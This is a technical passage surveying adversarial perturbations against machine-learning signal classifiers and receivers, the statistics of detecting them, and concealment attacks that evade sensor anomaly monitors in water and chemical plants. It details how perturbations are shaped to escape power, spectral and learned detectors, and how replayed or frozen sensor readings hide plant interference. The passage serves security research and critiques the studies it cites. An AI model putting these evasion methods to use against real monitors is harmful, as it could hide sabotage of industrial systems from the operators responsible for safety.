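| −4 dB | accuracy more than halved | 0.0003 | 99.7% |
| −3 dB | accuracy more than halved | 0.0006 | 96.3% |

The perturbation had to reach −2 dB to reduce the recogniser to random guessing, so the 99.7 percent figure comes from a test in which the recogniser still did better than chance. Kim and colleagues report that the link remains reliable at −2 dB and higher if all the antennas carry the same data. This makes the link sturdier but slower than in the tests described above, where each antenna carried different data.

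The results also show that BER can be a misleading measure of whether a link still works. If the errors at −4 dB had fallen on bits at random, only about 9 percent of 1,000-byte (8,000-bit) packets would have arrived without an error. Instead, the errors bunched together, because one bad channel estimate can ruin a whole packet, and Kim and colleagues found packets with nearly half of their bits wrong. If every lost packet had half its bits wrong, the BER at −4 dB would have been five times higher, so either some lost packets had fewer errors or the BER leaves some lost packets out.

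Whether the signal still does its job also depends on which job is meant. At −3 dB, one of the recognisers missed nearly every fall. GRAW is meant to do this to a recogniser used for spying, but the same perturbation would disable a fall detector that an elderly resident had chosen to install. Kim and colleagues leave the question of how to avoid disrupting legitimate devices to future work. They suggest switching GRAW on only when necessary, because strong protection noticeably degrades the link.

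### Signals that decode well and still look wrong

A receiver discards the parts of a signal that do not help it recover the bits, but another observer may look at them. The clearest case is BPSK, whose two symbols lie on the I axis. A synchronised receiver can ignore Q, so the functional definition places no limit on a perturbation there. In a BPSK example that Flowers and colleagues plotted, the perturbation is hard to see in the I samples but forms an obvious box-shaped pattern in the Q samples. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller could also detect their own FGSM perturbations, from a change in the signals' peak-to-average power ratio.

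Training for a low BER can make the problem worse. DelVecchio, Arndorfer and Headley (2020), in *Investigating a Spectral Deception Loss Metric for Training Machine Learning-based Evasion Attacks*, trained one network with only L_comm and another with only L_pwr. The two networks had nearly the same BER and eavesdropper accuracy, but very different spectra. The L_pwr perturbation had the shape of the original signal at lower power, while the L_comm perturbation was jagged and spread well outside the signal's band. The receiver's filter removes power outside the band, so the perturbation can spread there without causing bit errors. An eavesdropper can use the same filter to weaken the attack, or treat the odd spectrum as a sign of an attack.

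DelVecchio and colleagues replaced L_pwr with a loss that compares the perturbation's spectrum with the original signal's. The version that best confined the perturbation to the band also caused many more bit errors. Giving more weight to communication reduced the errors and barely changed the spectrum, but made the signal easier to classify.

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, measured what a filter does to an attack. They perturbed signals of 26 modulation schemes at a PSR of −20 dB, and the eavesdropper passed what it received through a filter slightly wider than the signal:

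| Attack | Fooled without filter | Fooled with filter | Drop in PSR from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.9% | 41.1% | 1.6 dB |
| PGD | 97.7% | 44.6% | 1.4 dB |
| PGD kept within the band | 92.8% | 90.2% | 0.3 dB |

The filter lowered the PSR of the ordinary attacks by only about 1.5 dB but halved their success, so those attacks evidently depended on the frequencies it removed. Wen and colleagues kept their perturbation within the band by filtering the gradient at every step, and it passed three other types of filter almost as well. They did not measure bit errors at the intended receiver, which is a serious gap because a perturbation that the eavesdropper's filter cannot remove will also pass through the receiver's filter.

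Wang and Wang (2026), in *Secure Communication via Modulation Order Confusion*, argue that an added perturbation always costs the receiver some bits, and propose changing the symbols themselves. In one of their schemes, the sender replaces each symbol at random with one of K symbols from a denser scheme. For example, each of the four QPSK symbols could become any of the four 16-QAM symbols in the same quadrant. The receiver knows the groups and translates back. The sender chooses the probabilities by solving

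minimise log K − (1/M) Σ H(p_m), so that BER ≤ η,

where M is the number of original symbols, H(p_m) is the entropy of the probabilities for symbol m, and η is the highest acceptable BER. The first expression measures how far the result is from a genuine signal of the denser scheme. It reaches zero when all K replacements are equally likely, and the signal then has the symbol statistics of real 16-QAM, with no leftover pattern for an eavesdropper to filter out. The BER appears as a hard limit here, and no norm is necessary. But this scheme requires a modified receiver, and it brings back the problem of spacing. Some of the 16-QAM symbols lie less than half as far from the neighbouring quadrant as the QPSK symbols they replace, so on a noisy link the sender has to use them less often and accept a poorer disguise.

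## Whether a statistical test can find the perturbation

A perturbation that causes no bit errors at the receiver still adds power to the channel, and anyone who records the channel can look for it. This observer only has to decide whether the samples look like ordinary noise or noise with something added, without decoding or classifying anything. For a simple version of the problem, statisticians can calculate how often the best possible observer will be wrong.

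### Noise, or noise plus something else

Suppose the observer has n real samples from a receiver and has already subtracted the legitimate signal. Without an attack, the samples are Gaussian noise with variance σ². With an attack, they also contain a perturbation, assumed to be Gaussian with power ρσ² and independent of the noise and from sample to sample. The factor ρ is the PNR as a plain ratio, so 0.1 means −10 dB. The two cases differ only in variance, which is σ² without an attack and σ²(1 + ρ) with one.

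For a single number y, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio measures how strongly y favours an attack:

ln[p₁(y)/p₀(y)] = (ρ/(1 + ρ)) · y²/(2σ²) − ½ ln(1 + ρ),

where p₁ is the probability density with the perturbation and p₀ the density without it. Adding this up over all samples gives a total that depends on the data only through the sum of the y². The best possible test is therefore a power meter with a threshold. If false alarms and missed attacks count equally, the observer should raise an alarm when the mean power exceeds σ²(1 + 1/ρ) ln(1 + ρ), which for ρ = 0.1 is 1.048 times the noise power.

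During an attack, y² averages σ²(1 + ρ). Putting this into the formula and multiplying by n gives the average evidence for the attack, called the relative entropy:

D = (n/2)(ρ − ln(1 + ρ)) ≈ nρ²/4 for small ρ.

The evidence is measured in nats, and 3 nats favour the attack by a factor of e³, or about 20 to 1. The approximation follows from ln(1 + ρ) ≈ ρ − ρ²/2. The terms in ρ cancel and leave a term in ρ², so halving the power of a weak perturbation cuts the evidence to about a quarter.

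Two inequalities turn this into error rates. Let α be the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of missing an attack. An observer who ignores the data and guesses has α + β = 1. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, use a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, to show that no test can do better than

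α + β ≥ 1 − √(D/2).

They calculate D with the two densities in swapped roles, which makes little difference for weak perturbations (0.56 instead of 0.60 nats in the example below). Once D exceeds 2 nats, the bound is negative and no longer limits the observer. A limit from the other side comes from Yu, Wei and Luo (2020), in *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels*. Their inequalities imply that the best test achieves at least

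α + β ≤ (2√(1 + ρ)/(2 + ρ))^(n/2).

Yu and colleagues also derive an exact formula for α + β, which amounts to reading two tail probabilities from a chi-squared distribution.

### What 256 numbers reveal

A common input for modulation classifiers has 128 IQ samples, or 256 real numbers. Exact error rates for examples of that length are:

| PNR | Examples observed | Relative entropy | False alarms | Missed attacks |
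|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 1 | 39 nats | 0.004% | 0.005% |
| −5 dB | 1 | 5.3 nats | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| −10 dB | 1 | 0.60 nats | 28% | 31% |
| −10 dB | 10 | 6.0 nats | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| −10 dB | 100 | 60 nats | below 0.00001% | below 0.00001% |

An observer testing a single example is almost certain to find a perturbation as strong as the noise, even though it counts as imperceptible under the 2018 rule of PNR ≤ 1. At a PNR of −10 dB, the observer is wrong about 30 percent of the time with one example, but a hundred perturbed examples are enough to detect the perturbation reliably.

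Longer inputs have the same effect as more examples. The attack on neural 5G receivers described earlier destroyed half of all message blocks with a perturbation spread over 3,584 complex values at a PNR of about −5 dB. If those values met the assumptions of this calculation, a single block would give the observer 149 nats of evidence.

Low error rates can still mean many false alarms. A receiver that records a million IQ samples per second fills about 7,800 examples per second, so a false-alarm rate of 0.004 percent produces an alarm about every three seconds. Giving equal weight to false alarms and missed attacks makes sense if attacks are as common as quiet periods. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, call that assumption clearly unrealistic. At 0 dB the observer can use a much stricter threshold that allows one false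 alarm in a billion examples, or about one every day and a half, and still miss only 1.3 percent of attacks.

### The square-root law

Bash and colleagues studied covert communication, in which a sender tries to reach a receiver without a third party, the warden, noticing the transmission. They proved that the sender can deliver a number of bits proportional to √n over n uses of a noisy channel while keeping α + β as close to 1 as desired. A sender who tries to send more than that will, as n grows, either be detected by a warden with only a power meter or fail to get the message through.

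The reason is the ρ² in the relative entropy. To keep nρ²/4 constant, the sender has to reduce ρ in proportion to 1/√n. If α + β must stay above 1 − ε, where ε is here the observer's permitted advantage over guessing, the bound of Bash and colleagues gives

ρ ≤ 2√2 · ε/√n.

For a single example of 256 numbers and ε = 0.1, the limit is a PNR of −17.5 dB. The exact formula allows −16.5 dB, so this bound is about 1 dB stricter than necessary. For an attack that lasts a hundred examples, the limit falls to −27.5 dB. Anyone who sets a PNR limit for concealment therefore needs to specify how long the attacker expects to be observed.

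An attacker's task is easier than a covert sender's in one respect, because a perturbation does not have to carry a message. But both need a secret. In the proof, the sender and receiver share a codebook that the warden has never seen, and Wang and colleagues note that covert communication is impossible without such a key if the warden receives exactly what the receiver does. The attacker's secret is the exact waveform of the perturbation.

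A universal perturbation can lose this secrecy if the attacker keeps reusing it, because an observer who knows its waveform and timing can correlate the samples with the waveform instead of measuring their power. The relative entropy is then nρ/2, which grows with ρ rather than ρ². In one example at −10 dB, the relative entropy rises from 0.6 to 12.8 nats, and α + β falls from 59 percent to about 1 percent.

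### When the noise level is uncertain

The calculation assumes that the observer knows the noise power σ². At a PNR of −10 dB, the perturbation raises the total power by only 0.4 dB. If the observer's estimate of σ² could be off by half a decibel, the observer cannot distinguish this rise from an error in the estimate. A longer recording does not help, because the error does not average out. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) includes the same condition in its account of the square-root law, stating that an ordinary power meter detects a sender who exceeds the limit if the noise power is known.

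Deliberate interference can create this uncertainty. In *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), a jammer randomly changes its noise power from one time slot to the next, without knowing when the sender transmits. The warden's best test is still a threshold on total power, but the sender no longer has to reduce its power as the message gets longer. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) reaches a similar result for a warden who is merely unsure of the noise level. The sender can maintain a steady data rate with a low probability of detection, although the rate falls to zero as that probability does.

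Uncertainty about the noise level gives the attacker some signal power to use but does not make the perturbation undetectable. A perturbation that starts during a steady stretch of noise causes a step in the power, which an observer can notice without knowing the absolute noise level.

### When the signal is still there

Subtracting the legitimate signal is difficult. A receiver that has decoded the message can reconstruct the transmitted waveform, but it must also estimate how the channel changed it. At an SNR of 20 dB, if 1 percent of the signal's power remains after subtraction, that residue is as strong as the noise and can easily hide a perturbation at −10 dB. Subtraction is even harder for an eavesdropper who cannot decode the message. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) instead assumes that the warden has all the information that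 could physically be obtained about the protocol, timing, noise, calibration and public part of the signal. To first order, the power limit is then 2σ²√(δ/n), where δ is the permitted relative entropy. Wang and colleagues found the same limit for a channel containing only noise.

The observer can avoid the problem if the perturbation extends beyond the signal's frequency band, where there would otherwise be only noise. In the DeepReceiver simulation described earlier, the signal occupies 19 percent of the sampled band. If a perturbation spreads its power evenly across the sampled band, an observer who looks only at the other 81 percent gets 81 percent of the evidence without subtracting anything.

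### When the perturbation is not Gaussian

Wang and colleagues show that, among perturbations with the same power, a Gaussian one gives the smallest relative entropy. The figures above are therefore the least evidence that an observer with a full statistical description of the perturbation could expect. For weak perturbations, though, the distribution of individual values makes little difference. Bash and colleagues repeated their calculation for symbols that are either +a or −a at random, the two values that FGSM gives to each I and Q, and got the same leading term, nρ²/4. The signs in a real FGSM perturbation are not random, so their pattern is more likely to reveal it than the distribution of its values.

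The assumption that the perturbation is independent of the noise fails when the attacker edits a recording instead of transmitting, because the attacker can then see the noise and partly cancel it. The total power of w + δ, where w is the noise, is ‖w‖² + 2w·δ + ‖δ‖², so a perturbation with w·δ = −‖δ‖²/2 leaves the power unchanged and a power meter cannot detect it. If the perturbation is 10 dB below the noise, this takes a correlation of only −0.16 between the two. An attacker who transmits cannot do this, because the receiver adds its noise only when the signal arrives.

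### Testing the shape of the signal

A test based on a signal's shape can work without a known noise level. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller tried two such tests on FGSM perturbations with ε = 0.1, using four modulation schemes and signals of 1,024 IQ samples, or roughly 100 symbols. The attack lowered a classifier's accuracy from 99.9 to 48 percent.

The first test uses the peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR). Each modulation scheme has a typical distribution of PAPR values, which does not change when a signal is amplified or weakened. If the classifier reports one scheme and the PAPR is more typical of another, the signal may have been perturbed. The second test uses the classifier's output, a list of probabilities pᵢ for the possible schemes. It computes the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is low when one scheme has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread across many. With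 a fully trained classifier, the entropy was nearly always low for clean signals but varied widely for perturbed ones.

Both tests compare groups of signals. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two groups, and its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both groups came from the same distribution. The p-values for clean against perturbed signals were:

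| Scheme | PAPR, 50 signals | PAPR, 200 signals | Output entropy, 50 signals | Output entropy, 200 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0.00003 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻²² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸¹ |
| QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.00006 | 1.8 × 10⁻²² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶⁸ |
| 8-PSK | 0.00007 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| 16-QAM | 0.24 | 0.014 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻²² |

With 50 signals, the PAPR test found the attack for every scheme except 16-QAM. The peaks of a 16-QAM signal depend heavily on the message, so its PAPR varies a lot even without an attack. With the full dataset, the p-value for 16-QAM was below 10⁻¹⁰ as well.

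As a control, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller compared clean signals with other clean signals. Two of these comparisons with 50 signals also gave low p-values, 0.0044 for the PAPR of BPSK and 0.02 for the output entropy of 16-QAM, so an observer using the usual threshold of 0.05 would have raised two false alarms. For BPSK, the p-value with 200 signals was 0.99. When two groups come from the same distribution, p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so a control value close to 1 is not the ideal they take it to be. A single comparison therefore gives little information about how often the test would raise a false alarm, and estimating that rate would take many comparisons of clean signals.

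The tests also need a lot of data. If the signals had a mean power of 1, the perturbation's PSR was −17 dB, so the PNR was at least −3 dB at SNRs of 14 dB and above, where the classifier worked best. An observer who knew the noise level and could subtract the signal would get almost 100 nats from one such example. The PAPR test doesn't require knowing the noise level or subtracting the signal, but it needs dozens of signals, all perturbed.

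Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller expect the PAPR test to survive transmission because a channel treats high and low amplitudes alike. That holds for a constant gain but not for echoes. They don't claim the same for the entropy test, because a classifier trained on clean data may also be unsure about ordinary signals that have passed through a real channel. An attacker could probably also evade the entropy test by perturbing the signal until the classifier is confident of the wrong answer. FGSM, which takes only one step, does not try to do this.

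### A term for the spectrum

Attackers have responded by optimising for concealment as well. An early example is the spectral loss that DelVecchio and colleagues used in 2020 in place of the power term in their combined loss. It averages the difference between the Fourier transforms of the original signal and the perturbation across all frequencies. One version squares each difference, and the other uses the Huber loss, which squares differences up to 1 and grows linearly beyond that, so a few extreme values cannot dominate training.

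The squared version hardly improved on the old power term. The Huber version kept far more of the perturbation inside the band but caused the extra bit errors described in the previous section. As written, the spectral loss is zero when the perturbation is an exact copy of the signal, which would double the signal's amplitude without disguising it. The loss rewards a matching shape but does not keep the power low. This may be why training with the squared version alone gave the same bit error rate as an unaltered signal.

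DelVecchio and colleagues kept the perturbation in the band, so an observer can't look for it outside the band, where it would be easiest to find. They judged the spectra by eye and did not measure how much harder detection became.

### A discriminator that looks for non-Gaussian noise

Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, trained a detector along with the attack. The team included Goeckel and Towsley, two of the three authors of the square-root law. A receiver can send itself known pilot signals, subtract them from what arrives and average the remainder, which reveals any perturbation that is always the same. Their attacker therefore trains a generator G, a network that turns random numbers z into a new perturbation each time. In essence, the training solves

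maximise E[ Σ L(f(y + G(z)), f(y)) ] + w · R(G(z)), with ‖G(z)‖² ≤ p.

The first term is the damage to the receiver f over many received signals y, and p is the power budget. R comes from a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the perturbations from Gaussian noise. R is high when the discriminator classifies a perturbation as noise, and w is the weight on R. Another term, omitted here, keeps successive perturbations different.

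Bahramali and colleagues tested this on an autoencoder link, in which one neural network encodes the message and another decodes it. Each block carries four bits in seven complex values, and the PSR was −6 dB:

| Weight w | Discriminator's F1 score | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | strongest |
| 50 | 0.61 | slightly weaker |
| 500 | 0.53 | much weaker, but still many more block errors than without an attack |

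The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of perturbations found. When half of the inputs are perturbations, random guessing scores 0.5, which Bahramali and colleagues treat as perfect concealment. But a detector that labels every input a perturbation scores 0.67, so the F1 scores of 0.61 and 0.53 are hard to translate into error rates.

The larger problem is that the discriminator was trained to compare the perturbations with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation, so it could not use power as a clue. In practice, the perturbation is added to noise that is already there. The tests covered SNRs from 0 to 14 dB, and at 14 dB a PSR of −6 dB makes the perturbation about six times as strong as the noise. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, one block of 14 real numbers would then provide 30 nats. A power meter could therefore still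 detect the perturbation, even though the generator had learned to imitate the shape of noise.

The discriminator had an easy task in that it saw each perturbation alone, without the signal or the receiver's noise. But it had only one hidden layer of 50 units, and a larger network, or one that examined many blocks together, might have found patterns it missed.

### Limits in time and frequency

The band-limited attack that Wen and colleagues published in 2025 also restricts when the perturbation is present. After the last filtered gradient step, the attacker uses Grad-CAM to score, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the signal contributes to the classifier's output. The attacker then deletes the perturbation wherever the score is below 0.6.

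The complete attack succeeded twice as often as ordinary PGD against an eavesdropper with a filter. Wen and colleagues did not test the limit in time separately, so how much it contributed to that result is unknown.

They call a perturbation better concealed if more of its power gets through the filter. This is a sensible measure of whether the attack will still work, but a poor measure of whether anyone will notice it, since power that passes the filter also reaches any detector behind it. Their test signals had an SNR of 18 dB and the PSR was −20 dB, so the PNR was −2 dB. Over 1,024 IQ samples, this gives a relative entropy of about 145 nats for an observer who can subtract the signal. Detection is easier still if the same power is confined to part of the recording and the observer knows where to look. For a weak perturbation present a quarter of the time, the relative entropy in that quarter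 is four times what it would be over the whole recording if the same power were spread evenly.

### Waveforms that overlap in a plot

Some papers infer from a plot that a perturbation is hidden. In *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack on Intelligent End-to-End Autoencoder-based Communication System*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a perturbation to more than double the block error rate of an autoencoder link at an SNR of 8 dB and a PNR of 0 dB. They then plotted the received waveform with and without the perturbation and, because the two almost overlapped, concluded that "the covertness can be guaranteed".

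At these settings, the perturbation has 16 percent of the signal's power, so its typical amplitude is 40 percent of the signal's. This change should be visible at an ordinary plotting scale. Each block has only seven numbers, and the best test on a single block would have α + β of about 53 percent, so the observer would often be wrong. But after 37 blocks, which carry 148 bits of message, the relative entropy reaches 40 nats and detection is almost certain under the same assumptions as before.

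Chen and colleagues trained their generator against a discriminator that compared received signals with and without the perturbation, noise included. This comparison is a better test than the plot, and it is closer to an observer's real task than the comparison in Bahramali and colleagues' work. However, Chen and colleagues did not report how often the discriminator was right.

The attacks in *Intelligent Disruption* (2026), described as "undetectable" in its subtitle, are likewise designed to deviate only slightly from the original waveform. A small deviation keeps ρ low, but the observer's chances of detecting it also depend on n, which a plot of a short stretch of signal does not show.

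A statistical test can detect perturbations that are hard to see in a plot. In Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller's plot of a QPSK signal, the perturbation is almost invisible in the I and Q samples and somewhat clearer in the amplitude. The PAPR test gave a p-value of 0.0004 on 50 QPSK signals with perturbations of the same size.

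## Sensor readings checked by automatic monitors

A factory, power station or water network has dozens or hundreds of sensors, and physics ties their readings together. A tank's level rises only if more water flows in than out, and two pressure gauges on the same pipe rise and fall together. An automatic monitor can learn such relations from records of normal operation. For each sensor s, a model f_s predicts the reading from the readings of the other sensors, y₋ₛ, and the monitor compares the prediction with the actual reading y_s:

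r_s = y_s − f_s(y₋ₛ), with an alarm if |r_s| > τ_s.

The difference r_s is called the residual, and τ_s is its threshold. An attacker who must not set off the alarm is limited by τ_s instead of the budget ε. This threshold restricts how much the sensors may disagree, but doesn't restrict how much their readings may change.

### Two gauges on one pipe

Suppose gauges A and B both cover 0 to 10 bar, and friction in the pipe makes B read 0.5 bar less than A. The monitor predicts A as B + 0.5 and sounds an alarm if the residual exceeds 0.2 bar. When the attack occurs, A reads 6.0 bar and B reads 5.5.

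| Change to A | Change to B | Largest change, share of full scale | Residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 bar | none | 3% | 0.3 bar | yes |
| +0.15 bar | −0.15 bar | 1.5% | 0.3 bar | yes |
| +2.0 bar | +2.0 bar | 20% | 0 | no |

The image budget of 8/255 of full scale, or 0.31 bar, would allow the first two attacks and forbid the third, which is the opposite of what the monitor does. The monitor's rule is |δ_A − δ_B| ≤ 0.2, where δ_A and δ_B are the two changes. If one plots δ_A against δ_B, the allowed changes form a diagonal strip that ends only where a gauge reaches the end of its range. (The shared noise in the CERN study gave a similar strip, but a short one.)

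An attacker who controls only gauge A can shift its reading by 0.2 bar without triggering the monitor, so gaining control of gauge B would help the attacker far more than a looser threshold would. A third sensor that the attacker cannot reach, such as a meter on the pump's power supply, could again limit how far the attacker can shift both gauges together undetected.

Some monitors compare a sensor with its own past instead, and these limit the speed of a change more than its size. If the model predicts that each reading will equal the one before, with a threshold of 0.02 bar, a drift of 0.01 bar per reading never sets off the alarm. After 300 readings the gauge is wrong by 3 bar. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) can catch smaller but persistent residuals:

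S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + |r_t| − k), with an alarm if S_t > h.

With k = 0.1 bar and h = 0.5 bar, a steady residual of 0.2 bar sets off the alarm at the sixth reading. A residual of 0.1 bar and the slow drift can both continue indefinitely without setting it off.

### Combining the limits

Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem with three kinds of limit. The attacker wants to make a critical reading ỹ_c as low as possible, for example so that a controller keeps heating a reactor that is already too hot:

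minimise ỹ_c, so that

- |ỹ_s − f_s(ỹ₋ₛ)| ≤ τ_s for every monitored sensor,
- |ỹ_s − y_s| ≤ η_s for every sensor, and
- ‖ỹ − y‖₀ ≤ B.

Here y is the vector of true readings and ỹ is the vector that the monitor and controller receive. The second condition is an L∞ budget with a separate limit for each sensor, and any of these limits can be infinite. The third allows the attacker to alter at most B sensors. The first is the hardest to satisfy because the predictions also use the altered readings. Changing one sensor's reading can therefore set off the alarm for a sensor the attacker didn't alter.

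The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. If the monitor uses linear regression, standard software can solve the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which a yes-or-no variable for each sensor records whether the attacker alters that sensor. For neural networks, Ghafouri and colleagues replaced each network with a linear approximation around the current readings and solved for a small step. They then tested the result on the real networks and halved the step if it would have caused an alarm.

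The attack was tested on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 control variables. Five monitors predicted the critical readings, such as the reactor's pressure and temperature, from 36 other measurements and nine control inputs. In one example, false readings caused the reactor's pressure to pass 3,000 kilopascals, beyond its safety limit, after two hours.

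Neural networks predicted normal readings more accurately than linear regression, but they often let the attacker shift the critical reading much further. The attacker in these tests had full knowledge of the plant, the models and the thresholds. Even so, low prediction error on normal data appears to be a poor guide to how tightly a monitor limits an attack.

Operators can also tune the thresholds to limit the damage an attack can do. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly lowered the threshold for the sensor on which an undetected attack did the most damage and raised it for the sensor on which it did the least, keeping the total number of false alarms about the same. With linear regression, this considerably reduced the worst damage. Their target was one false alarm an hour, or one in every 100 time steps of the simulation. Operators who want fewer false alarms need higher thresholds, which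 let an attacker change the readings more without being detected.

These monitors used only readings from a single moment. A sudden jump would pass if all the related sensors jumped together.

### Replaying old readings

In a concealment attack, the attacker is already interfering with the plant and alters the sensor readings to hide it. The original readings are abnormal and the altered ones have to look normal, so keeping the perturbation small is of little use. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) instead limits the number of sensors the attacker can alter.

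The attack targeted a monitor built on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings and reproduces abnormal ones poorly. The monitor averages the squared residuals (the differences between actual and reproduced readings) across all sensors, smooths the result over a short time window, and compares it with a threshold. In most of the tests, the threshold was the 99.5th percentile of the errors on normal data. A limit on the average leaves an attacker more room than separate limits on each sensor, because a large residual on one sensor can go undetected if the others are small.

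The data came from two water distribution systems. BATADAL is a simulated town network with 43 variables, recorded every 15 minutes. WADI is a physical testbed in Singapore, from which the researchers used 82 variables, recorded every second. They compared three ways to hide an attack:

- Replay copies readings that the same sensors gave at the same time of day on an earlier, normal day.
- The white-box search knows the monitor. It finds the sensor with the largest residual, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, keeps the best one and repeats.
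- The learned attack does not know the monitor. It trains its own autoencoder on recorded normal data and uses it to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones.

The table gives the monitor's recall, the share of attacked time steps it flagged. Without concealment, recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI.

| System | Variables controlled | Replay | White-box search | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
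| BATADAL | 43 of 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL | 25 of 43 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| BATADAL | 4 of 43 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| WADI | 82 of 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI | 30 of 82 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| WADI | 4 of 82 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Replaying readings from normal operation for every variable hid the attack almost completely. Replaying only about half of the variables on BATADAL made the monitor flag 94 percent of the attacked time steps, far more than when the attacker hid nothing, because the replayed values were inconsistent with the unaltered readings from the other sensors.

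Erba and colleagues' results support only a weaker version of their conclusion that replay raises more alarms whenever the attacker controls less than 95 percent of the variables. On BATADAL, replay raised recall when the attacker controlled 35 of the 43 variables but lowered it with 40, or 93 percent. On WADI, where recall was originally 0.68, replay raised it only when the attacker controlled between 15 and 60 of the 82 variables. Recall fell to 0.55 with 70 variables, and it was also below 0.68 with ten or fewer, dropping to 0.44 with four.

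Which sensors the attacker controls seems to matter as much as how many. For the figures in the table, the researchers chose the variables that their own attacks had altered most often, which is a best case for the attacker. They also tested an attacker who controlled one programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer connected to a group of sensors. On BATADAL, replay from one controller lowered recall to 0.36, nearly as far as the other two methods did, perhaps because sensors at one site mostly depend on one another. On WADI, replay from one controller hardly helped the attacker, while the white-box search lowered recall to 0.12.

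The researchers also ran the two new attacks live on the WADI testbed, with control of all the sensors. They interfered with the plant in five ways. The monitor detected four of these when the attacks were not used to conceal them, and none when they were. The learned attack took about 5 milliseconds per set of readings, well within the plant's ten-second reporting interval.

### Frozen sensors that raise no alarm

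To test whether monitors trained on normal data learn the physics of a system, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, distinguished three properties that false readings can violate. Readings are spatially consistent if those from different sensors fit together, temporally consistent if each follows plausibly from earlier ones, and statistically consistent if their values have the usual mean, spread and noise.

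They then tried to fool four published monitors with readings that took no knowledge of the plant to produce. One attack froze each sensor at its average value. Another drew random Gaussian values with the sensor's usual mean and standard deviation, and the third replayed old data. The table gives the recall:

| What the monitor checks | No concealment | Frozen values | Random values | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
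| One sensor's pattern over time | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Rules that link many sensors and actuators | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| One sensor's forecast from its past, with CUSUM | 0.28 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| Three sensors at two moments, 100 steps apart | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Three of the four monitors accepted constant readings, although someone looking at a plot would soon notice that every line had gone flat. In the rule-based monitor, many rules apply only after an event, such as a pump switching on. Frozen readings contain no events, so those rules never applied. Freezing four of the 43 variables lowered recall to 0.01. A constant is also the easiest signal to predict for the monitor that forecasts a sensor from its own past. That monitor detected random values with the usual standard deviation, but its recall dropped to 0.005 when the deviation was halved.

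The fourth monitor was a classifier that used readings from all three sensors at two moments. Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it with readings from only one moment, and freezing each sensor at its median then reduced recall from 0.99 to zero. When they retrained it with only one sensor at two moments, all the attacks succeeded. The monitor therefore needed readings from more than one sensor and more than one moment, but replaying all three sensors evaded it even then. When the attacker could replay only two of the three, recall was still 0.77.

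The comparison between monitors is less certain than the individual results. The fourth monitor covered only three simulated sensors, and its training data, unlike that of the others, included examples of abnormal operation. The researchers also had to rebuild the second and third monitors from their published descriptions, and could not reproduce the rule-based monitor's original results on its own datasets.

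### One change for each moment

If a model's sliding window holds 96 readings and moves forward one reading at a time, most readings appear in 96 windows. An attack such as PGD, applied to each window separately, can change the same reading in 96 different ways. A real system records each reading once, and rewriting it for every new window would be easy to notice in the stored data.

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, therefore required a single change p_t for each time t. If reading v_t is at position l in window n and at position j in window i, then

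δ(n, l) = δ(i, j) = p_t, with |p_t| ≤ 0.1 · |v_t|.

Their attack computes p_t by adding up the gradients from all windows that contain v_t and stepping in the direction of the sum's sign. It repeats this ten times, with momentum to steady the direction.

The second condition limits each change to 10 percent of the reading, so the budget depends on where the scale has its zero. The unit therefore matters, as it does for budgets based on the variance. A temperature recorded as 20 °C can change by up to 2 °C, but the same temperature recorded as 68 °F can change by up to 6.8 °F, or about 3.8 °C. A reading of zero cannot change at all.

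The single-change rule makes an attack much weaker. Su and colleagues measured the increase in squared error for TimesNet, a forecasting model, on road traffic data:

| Attack (model known) | Separate change in every window | One change per reading |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | +86% | +3.8% |
| PGD | +60% | +2.8% |
| Summed gradients | – | +15.5% |

Most of the damage that the ordinary attacks did to this model therefore depended on contradictory changes. To make FGSM and PGD follow the rule, Su and colleagues randomly picked one of the many changes for each reading. This method is crude, and averaging the changes might have worked better, so the new attack's advantage over these baselines may be overstated.

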